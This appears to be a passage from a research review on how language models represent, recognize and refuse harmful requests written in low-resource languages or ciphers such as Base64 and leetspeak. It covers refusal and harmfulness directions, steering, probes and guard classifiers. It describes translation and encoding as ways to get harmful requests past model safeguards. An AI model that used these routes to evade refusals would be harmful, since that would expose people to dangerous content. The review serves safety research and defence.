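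For its later layers to treat several languages alike, a multilingual model must learn to represent them in the same coordinates. Shared tokens probably help by giving the languages common reference points. This could explain why Kallini's models transferred so poorly without shared tokens, even though Zhou's separate models are easy to align. Without shared tokens, a model might arrange its two languages similarly but orient them differently, so a classifier trained on English would fail on the other language. Fitting a rotation between the two languages' representations in Kallini's models would test this.

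The same distinction may matter for ciphers. ROT13 preserves the structure of English exactly, but web text contains little of it, and tokens in ROT13 text rarely mean what they do in English. A model may therefore see too little ROT13 to learn how its tokens relate to one another, and too few tokens with shared meanings to connect it to plain English.

### Training models to align languages

If similar hidden states help a model transfer what it has learned, making them more similar should improve its results in other languages. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alternated ordinary fine-tuning with training on parallel sentences. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$ in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, they minimized

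$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_s, h_t))}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \exp(\cos(h_s, h_v))}$$

where each $h$ is a sentence's average hidden state at a middle layer. The loss falls when the translation becomes more similar to the sentence than the other candidates are.

They tested this on slot filling, in which a model picks out details such as the time or place from a request. The models learned the task in five languages, and alignment training covered five others, with as little as a few hundred sentence pairs each. The table shows the effect on those five others, except for retrieval accuracy, which covers all 20 languages in the experiment.

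| Model | Slot-filling score (F1) | Translation retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.7 → 55.5 | 39.4% → 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.6 → 46.5 | 20.9% → 20.5% |

Qwen improved at the task but not at retrieval, so better alignment as measured here cannot explain its improvement. Over all 15 languages without task training, the gains were smaller, at 1.5 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. Llama gained only 0.5 points in languages with non-Latin scripts.

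In the 32-layer Llama, applying the alignment loss at layer 8 produced worse transfer than ordinary fine-tuning. Applying it at layer 16 or layer 32 improved transfer, with more even gains across languages at layer 16. On a task with longer texts, alignment training lowered the average score in the languages with task data by one point, mainly because the Chinese score fell.

Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, aligned a different part of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at each layer chooses the subnetworks, or experts, that process each token. The group averaged the router's weights over a sentence to get $\bar{p}$, which describes how much the sentence uses each expert. They then trained the model to use similar experts for a sentence and its English translation:

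$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{M}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar{p}_{\text{English},l} \,\Vert\, \bar{p}_{\text{other},l}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of middle layers and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The group added this loss to ordinary next-token training on 200,000 samples per language.

Across 14 combinations of model and language, the router loss raised average benchmark scores by 0.9 points over the same training without it. The largest gain was 2.1 points, and no combination got worse. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden states for other languages also became more similar to those for English. In a small comparison on Hungarian and Sinhala, aligning routers worked better than aligning hidden states directly.

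Bandarkar and colleagues consider this causal evidence that alignment improves multilingual performance, but the comparison models did not receive the English sentences. Repeating the training with mismatched English sentences would show how much of the gain depends on shared meaning.

### The cost for cultural knowledge

Stronger alignment can also make a model worse at questions whose answers depend on location, such as a question in Greek about the emergency number. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* measured this effect in the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B by asking, in six languages, general-knowledge questions and questions about local customs. The researchers removed place names from the local questions, so the model had to infer the location from the language.

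All four alignment methods tested improved general knowledge on average but reduced accuracy on local questions. The middle-layer loss from Liu and Niehues improved general knowledge the most, by 2.3 percentage points. A method that trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question gained 1.9 points but dropped 3.4 on local questions, the largest drop of the four. Fine-tuning on translated instructions gained 0.9 points and had the smallest drop on local questions.

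The training data may have caused part of the loss, because the researchers translated the instructions and answers from English. But alignment itself probably contributes too, because the loss of local knowledge varied among the methods that trained on these translations, and steering toward English caused a loss without any training.

The researchers partly reversed the loss with a steering vector computed from questions with and without their local context. It worked best at layer 28, while steering toward English worked best at layer 20. Using both kinds of steering improved general and local knowledge together, but the most strongly aligned models benefited less. This kind of steering could not recover some cultural knowledge, and the researchers conclude that alignment permanently erases it, but further training on local text might still recover it.

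## Recognition and refusal of translated harmful requests

Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer the same request in a language with little training text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

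These studies looked only at answers, so they cannot show whether, in this mismatched generalization, the model's hidden states fail to represent the harm or represent it without triggering a refusal.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depends largely on one direction in the hidden states. They found it by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. Because models usually refuse the harmful requests and accept the harmless ones, the difference between the averages mixes refusal with harmfulness. But many researchers assumed that the direction also represents harmfulness.

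Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by using two positions in the prompt. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens follow the user's instruction and mark the start of the reply. The group computed the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}^{\,\text{instruction end}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{instruction end}}_{\text{harmless}} \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}^{\,\text{prompt end}}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{prompt end}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

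Here $\bar{h}$ is an average hidden state. To check what each position represents, they looked at requests that the model handled wrongly:

| Request | Most similar group at the end of the instruction | Most similar group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | harmful requests | accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | harmless requests | refused requests |

The states group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers another explanation for the last column, that the model has misjudged these requests by the end of the prompt.

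A steering test counts against that explanation. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1.

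They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A single harmfulness direction may therefore fit some kinds of harm better than others.

Later work supports the separation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that skip layers to save computation. It found that harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions and introduces a training method that couples them.

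### Harm scores in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the two explanations on three models. It used machine translations of 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 23 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of a large web archive. The low-resource group was Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests.

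| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the models refused about 10% of harmless requests, so they still treated the two kinds of request differently.

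The group then computed a harmfulness direction $v$ from the ten high-resource languages together, scaled it to length one, and gave every request the score

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Most languages had AUCs above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above chance. If the models had no information about harm in low-resource languages, harmful and harmless requests would have similar scores and the AUC would be near 0.5. Some languages had both a high AUC and a low refusal rate.

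However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so it stays the same if all scores fall by the same amount. Suppose harmful English requests score 8, 9 and 10, harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the model refuses any request that scores above 6. If all scores are five points lower in Swahili, the harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and the harmless ones −4, −3 and −2. The AUC is still 1, but the model no longer refuses any of the harmful requests.

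The steering results were consistent with this. Adding the direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but it took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. For some requests, no amount produced a refusal.

The group calls its vector a harmfulness direction, but computed it at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao's group found that refusal matters most. Other researchers compute the same difference there and call it a refusal direction. A low score could therefore mean that the model represents less harm, or that it represents the harm but has moved less toward refusing. Measuring at the end of the instruction instead would help to separate these cases.

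### Repairing refusal with a few examples

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples in each language should be enough to correct the shift. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. They then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model writes its answer, the method adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier labelled the request harmful and removes it otherwise.

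Refusal of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The models' accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. The next table shows selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 64 target-language examples |
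|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The classifier worsened Llama's results until it had examples in the target language. Using the same data, two earlier steering methods reached average selectivities of 33.6 and 6.8, compared with 54.5 for the new method.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful requests that the classifier labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier labelled correctly but the model answered even with the direction added. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier identified 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful requests after the intervention had been triggered.

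The study's title overstates its evidence. Many of the failures cannot be explained by a complete absence of harm information, but weaker recognition could still contribute. The study also used an automatic judge to identify refusals. The judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers, and its errors mostly overcounted refusals.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A high AUC is less impressive if the harmless requests are easy to tell from the harmful ones for other reasons. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from a collection of general instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic, wording and length. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.69 on a similar set.

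They trained linear probes on English and applied them to nine other languages, first with such easy requests and then with XSTest. This benchmark contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Length alone gives an AUC of only 0.53 on XSTest. The table shows the probes' AUCs in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Easy harmless requests | Harmless requests that look harmful |
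|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya-Expanse-8B gave similar results, with 0.55 for Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that the AUCs found by Aziz's group cannot disprove this.

To check whether poor translation could explain the drop, they translated the requests back into English. The back-translations from Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched the originals about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in the others. This control is useful but incomplete, because it measures overlapping characters. A translation can match most of the original and still lose the one word that makes a question about killing a process harmless. The harmful requests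 also differed between the two tests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop.

The choice of layer could also affect how well the probe transfers. Balani and Panda picked the layer where the probe worked best in English, which was layer 23 of 28 in Qwen for the harder test. A model's representations of translations are usually less alike that late in the network, so a probe in the middle might transfer better. But in Aya the layer was 20 of 32, much closer to the middle, and the drop was about as large.

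Splitting words into many tokens explains at most part of the pattern. Telugu needed about eight Qwen tokens per English word. Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic, but its AUC fell much less.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found even less transfer. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and asked how much of the English direction $r_{\text{en}}$ remains in the direction $r_\ell$ computed for another language:

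$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

At layer 16, this share was below 10%, and often negative, in 11 of the 12 pairings of a language with Mistral, Llama or Qwen2.5. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers had also rewritten the translated requests to fit local culture, but this hardly changed the directions. The cosine similarity between the directions for the literal and localized versions was 0.95 to almost 1, so unfamiliar cultural references are unlikely to be the main problem.

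The negative shares are hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz's group. In Qwen2.5, Swahili and Amharic had retained shares of about −1%, so harmful requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Aziz's group found AUCs far above chance for the same languages in a Qwen2.5 model, only one layer earlier. Oppong's group used different requests and a direction derived from English alone. If the type of request explains most of the difference, models may recognize blatant harm in these languages but miss subtler cases.

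### A late refusal step in Sarvam-30B

The failure to act is clearer in models with more training in the tested languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. They paired each harmful request with a matching harmless one, which made topic and wording less useful for telling the two apart. They then translated 100 pairs into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

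The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions of the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English. Language was hard to identify at the same depth:

| Measurement | Early layer | Layer 11 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a language probe (guessing gives 17%) | 99.6% (layer 1) | 40% | 96% |
| Size of the difference between refused and answered requests | 2.2 (layer 4) | 13.7 | 81.7 |
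| Overlap of harm-related experts between English and the other languages | not reported | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The second row describes the step that produces refusal. Kompella and Mahajan measured the model's state where it outputs its verdict. They then subtracted the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones. This difference grew sharply in the late layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. A model can therefore represent harm similarly in all six languages and still refuse more often in some of them than in others.

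Steering shows that harmfulness influences refusal, even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the two directions came from different token positions. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

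Adding the direction at a single token did not produce a refusal. It made refusal words more likely at layer 10, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. In this model, the signal has to act throughout the written reasoning to produce a refusal. That reasoning was mostly in English, since 90% to 95% of its characters were plain Latin letters and symbols even when the request was in an Indian language.

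Refusal may depend on language because the experts whose use best predicts a harmful request differ between languages in later layers (last row of the table). Sarvam-30B sends each token to 6 of 128 experts per layer. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use best predicted that a request was harmful. English shared five to seven of these with each other language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, about the number expected by chance. The overlap also rose and then fell across the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Nobody has yet tested whether forcing the languages to use the same late experts would close this gap.

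Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm, but their measurements suggest that weaker detection plays some part. The harmfulness direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a probe for harm was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. These results resemble the lower scores that Aziz's group found.

### Refusal directions from different languages

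Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one language works in many others. They tested 14 languages and called a language safety-aligned if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba was the one language that clearly did not qualify, as Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English.

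Refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai all changed refusal across the other safety-aligned languages, and the directions were roughly parallel. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced harmful compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang's group attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. Their separation score only partly supports this. In Llama, it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model refuses far more reliably in German.

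Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without intervention, the model answered 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. The Belarusian refusal direction worked in most of the languages tested, much like the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably in any language, including their own.

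A model that already answers 92% of harmful requests can't become much more compliant, so Ivanova expressed each effect as a share of the change that was still possible. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had effects close to or below zero in both languages, but adding the English direction lowered harmful compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

Both findings can hold if the model has one refusal direction that researchers can recover only from languages in which it refuses. Suppose a hidden state contains the vector $r$ when the model refuses and lacks it otherwise. If the model refuses a share $p_\ell$ of harmful requests in language $\ell$ and almost no harmless ones, the difference between the averages is

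$$\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}} = p_\ell\, r + d_\ell$$

where $d_\ell$ covers everything else that distinguishes the two sets, such as their topics. Let $r$ have length 10 and $d_\ell$ have length 3, perpendicular to $r$. In English, with $p = 0.95$, the result has a cosine of 0.95 with $r$. In Tajik, with $p = 0.08$, the cosine is only 0.26. The Tajik vector would mostly reflect topic, even though the model uses the same $r$ whenever it does refuse in Tajik.

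Ivanova followed the procedure of Wang's group, which reduces this problem by dropping harmful requests with a negative refusal score before computing a direction. But few Bashkir or Tajik requests probably pass that filter, and the average of a small sample may be too noisy to recover $r$.

This account does not explain everything, because the English direction worked only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. The model may also fail to recognize or understand many of these requests. Ivanova took the directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25, so directions from other layers might have worked better. The experiment covered only one model, and no native speakers of the three languages checked the machine translations.

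### Harmless answers that are not refusals

A model that does not understand a harmful request can neither recognize the harm nor help with it, so its useless answer may look safe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested how often this happens. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages, each with the address of a web page the model could fetch. On average, the models fetched the page in 67.4% of cases when the request was not in English, compared with 46.9% when it was.

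After fetching the page, the four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers less often in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole (52.7%) than in English (64.3%). But the estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of failed answers rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the other four languages.

The researchers also asked the models to summarize each request's goal in English. The small models succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. When the researchers excluded copyright requests, harmful answers fell only for requests the models had not understood. For requests the models had understood, the rate of harmful answers was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages.

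An automated audit then sorted the answers that a judge had labelled harmless. The table shows part of the results for the small models and for four models whose weights are not public: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. An answer counts as failed if it is generic, incoherent or based on a misunderstanding.

| Request language | Small models: refusals | Small models: failed answers | Closed models: refusals | Closed models: failed answers |
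|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1% | 23.8% | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 47.9% | 49.6% | 92.2% | 4.5% |
| Swahili | 43.6% | 54.2% | 82.4% | 12.0% |
| Igbo | 27.3% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Lao | 23.3% | 71.2% | 88.2% | 8.2% |

The audit classified the remaining answers, up to about 7% in these rows, as at least partly harmful. The exact shares are uncertain because no human checked the audit's classifications and some vague answers may deliberately withhold help.

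A model's misunderstanding of requests can also distort the refusal rates in the studies by Aziz, Wang and Ivanova. An incoherent reply in Yoruba is scored as safe if a study counts harmful answers, but may be scored as compliance if it counts refusals. Some apparent failures to refuse could therefore be failures to understand the request. Researchers could separate these from failures to recognize harm or act on it by checking whether the model can summarize each request, then measuring harm scores and refusals only on the requests it understands.

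## Recognition and refusal of encoded harmful requests

In the translation studies, a model's failure to understand a request was mostly a complication. With encodings it is often the main result, because many models cannot read Base64 or an alphabet cipher at all. An encoded harmful request can therefore lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens inside the model | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
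| Not decoded | the hidden states do not represent the request | an unrelated answer or a blanket refusal |
| Decoded, harm not registered | the request is represented much like a harmless one | a harmful answer |
| Harm registered, not refused | the harm is represented but does not trigger a refusal | a harmful answer |
| Refused | the harm is represented and triggers a refusal | a refusal |

A model may refuse an encoded request because it recognizes the harm or because it cannot read the text, so a refusal, like a harmful answer, is ambiguous.

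### Refusals of unreadable text

Refusal rates alone can make a model look much safer than it is. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared harmful and harmless encoded prompts in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how well the models could decode each kind. The models could not read two of the encodings at all, and they refused nearly all prompts written in them, harmful or not. A test with only harmful prompts in these encodings would have given the models an almost perfect safety score.

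The models could read two other forms, look-alike letters and mathematical bold letters. In seven of the eight combinations of model and form, decoding scores, which range from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.02 between harmful and harmless prompts. The study therefore attributes the differences in refusal for these forms to the models' sensitivity to harm rather than their ability to read the text.

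### Invented tasks and misread leetspeak

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) counts misunderstandings separately from refusals. Maddula tested five open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests, each written in plain English and in six altered versions. Simple rules identified short refusals, and an automated judge classified the other responses. The table shows four of the seven versions and omits the few responses that could not be classified.

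| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Safe response | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Leetspeak | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Encoding requests in Base64 almost eliminated harmful answers, mainly because the models no longer understood the requests. The models gave 343 harmful answers to requests in plain English. When they received the same requests in Base64, they misunderstood 299 and responded safely to only 34.

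The models often wrote that they had decoded the Base64 and then responded to a harmless request they had made up. Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce and instructions for folding a paper airplane, while Gemma 3 4B planned a pineapple-themed birthday party. Mistral 7B was probably not changing the subject to avoid causing harm, since it gave harmful answers to 91% of the same requests in plain English.

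The models sometimes took the digits that replace letters in leetspeak literally. Mistral 7B, for example, read one leetspeak phrase as the dimensions of an image in pixels. It misunderstood 84% of the leetspeak requests, while Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 3%. GPT-OSS 20B, a larger open model, misunderstood 4% and responded safely to 94%.

The safe responses to Base64 are harder to interpret because Maddula counts a short refusal as safe even if it doesn't show that the model understood the request. Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 83% of the Base64 requests and Llama 3.1 8B to nearly three-quarters. Llama 3.1 8B also refused nearly all unreadable prompts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. A Mistral 7B model did too, although Mistral 7B almost never refused Base64 in Maddula's evaluation. The two studies worded their prompts differently and may also have classified confused answers differently.

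Misunderstandings may be somewhat less common than the table suggests. A human annotator checked 29 responses to leetspeak, Base64 and mixed alterations that the judge had classified as misunderstandings. The annotator agreed on 19 but considered six safe and two harmful. The models were also compressed to run on ordinary hardware, which may have made them worse at reading altered text. The results probably do not apply to the leading closed models, which can decode nearly every Base64 message in a simple test.

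### A harm classifier for languages and ciphers

Verma and colleagues detected harmful prompts from a model's hidden states instead of its answers. Their classifier, OMNIGUARD, is a small neural network that takes as input the average hidden state of a prompt at layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B, the layer with the highest U-Score for natural languages. They trained it on 2,800 prompts, half of them harmful, in 29 natural languages and 8 ciphers. Its accuracy was 86.2% on all 53 natural languages and 73.1% on all 20 ciphers.

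The cipher average covers the 8 ciphers used in training and 12 new ones, including Base64 and leetspeak. Eight of the new ciphers were alphabet shifts, and the training set already contained six other shifts, so most of the test required little generalization. On benchmarks translated from English, accuracy was 84.9% across all languages and ciphers and 81.9% across those not used in training. Part of this drop occurs because ciphers make up a larger share of the new set.

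A more serious problem is that a classifier could reach 73% on ciphers without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the guard models in the comparison almost never flags a prompt. It scores about 0% on five of the seven translated benchmarks and about 50% on the other two, so the five must contain almost only harmful prompts and the two must be about half harmless. A classifier that flagged everything would then have an average accuracy of

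$$\frac{5 \times 100\% + 2 \times 50\%}{7} \approx 86\%$$

The cipher average appears to cover the same seven benchmarks, because the guard that flags almost nothing scored 14% on ciphers, as expected for that mix of benchmarks. The stricter version of AegisGuard scored 83.2% on ciphers, ten points more than OMNIGUARD. It scored lower on low-resource languages (76.3%), which suggests that it flagged most encoded text as suspicious.

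OMNIGUARD's score of 86.2% on natural languages is also no higher than it would get by flagging every prompt as harmful. But on the two benchmarks that include harmless prompts, its accuracy averaged 75% to 77% across all 73 languages and ciphers, so it does distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in many of them. These averages don't show how well it does this in ciphers alone.

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the classifier works better in languages that the model understands. They measured understanding by how accurately Llama-3.3-70B judged the sentiment of film reviews, not by the U-Score. Languages with higher sentiment accuracy generally had higher harm-detection accuracy, but in some cases harm detection was fairly accurate while sentiment accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. A few recognizable words may reveal a dangerous topic but not the opinion in a review.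 The classifier may also have flagged unfamiliar text, which would raise its accuracy on these benchmarks without any recognition of harm.

### Harm scores before and after a model learns a cipher

A more direct test is to apply the same harm probe before and after a model learns to read a cipher. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and five ciphers in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained four kinds of probe on the original model to detect dangerous biological requests, then applied them without retraining to encoded text, both in the original model and in versions that had learned each cipher.

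| Model | AUC on encoded text |
|---|---|
| Before learning the cipher | 0.57–0.67 |
| After learning the cipher | 0.96–0.99 |

The researchers' own probe had an AUC of 0.999 on plain text, so it regained almost all of its accuracy once the model learned the cipher. The probes were not trained on these ciphers, so they could not have learned to associate them with harm. This is strong evidence that the harm signal was missing because the original model could not decode the text.

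The scores before learning were slightly better than guessing, but the model may not have decoded any of the text. Harmful and harmless conversations may differ in length, for example, and Zhang and colleagues found that such differences can remain after encoding and distort a probe's results.

The high scores after learning may also reflect an easy test, since an AUC of 0.999 on plain text suggests that the harmful and harmless conversations were easy to tell apart, perhaps by topic alone. When He and colleagues tested harmless plain-text prompts that mention dangerous biological agents, such as crossword clues, all the probes did worse. The cipher result therefore shows that the model recovered enough meaning to reveal a dangerous subject, but not necessarily enough to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on that subject.

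How well a probe trained on English transfers to encoded text could also depend on how the model learned the cipher. If light additional training encourages a model to reuse its English representations, as Fang and Marks suggested for ROT13, the probe would transfer especially well. A model that learned a cipher during its original training might represent encoded text differently.

### Missing meaning or a probe that does not transfer

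A probe trained on plain text may find no harm in encoded text because the model has not recovered the meaning, or because the model represents the harm along directions the probe does not measure. The first explanation is better for the five ciphers that He and colleagues tested, because the same probes worked once the model could read the text. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) found that a substitution cipher weakened an internal signal for sensitive requests by 66% to 88% in three models, but could not establish whether deeper layers recovered the meaning.

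Probes can also fail to transfer from plain text to ciphers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested versions of Llama-3.1-70B that had learned to read and answer harmful requests in ciphers. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success in detecting these requests. Adding a single family of ciphers to the probe's training sharply raised its accuracy on other ciphers, and adding more families raised it further.

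The improvement may only reflect the probe learning to flag any encoded text, because all the encoded prompts in the experiment were harmful and all the harmless ones were in plain text. This objection does not apply to the poor result of the probe trained only on plain text, which could not have learned that shortcut.

The two studies' results may differ partly because the 2025 study reports accuracy, while He and colleagues report AUC. If encoding lowers all harm scores equally, as may happen in low-resource languages, accuracy can fall while the AUC stays high. The 2025 study also probed only the last token's state at layer 32, whereas He and colleagues combined activations from all layers and many positions in the conversation.

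A better experiment would use harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher, matched for length and topic, and include only those the model can decode. Researchers could compare the AUC of a probe trained on plain text with that of a probe trained on encoded text. If only the second probe worked, the model would be representing harm in encoded text differently from harm in plain text. If both worked but the model still answered the harmful requests, it would be more likely that the model had recognized the harm and failed to refuse than that it had missed the harm. The translation studies provide evidence that several models recognize harm without refusing, but the cipher studies have not yet separated this failure from the effects of decoding and of training a model to answer encoded requests.
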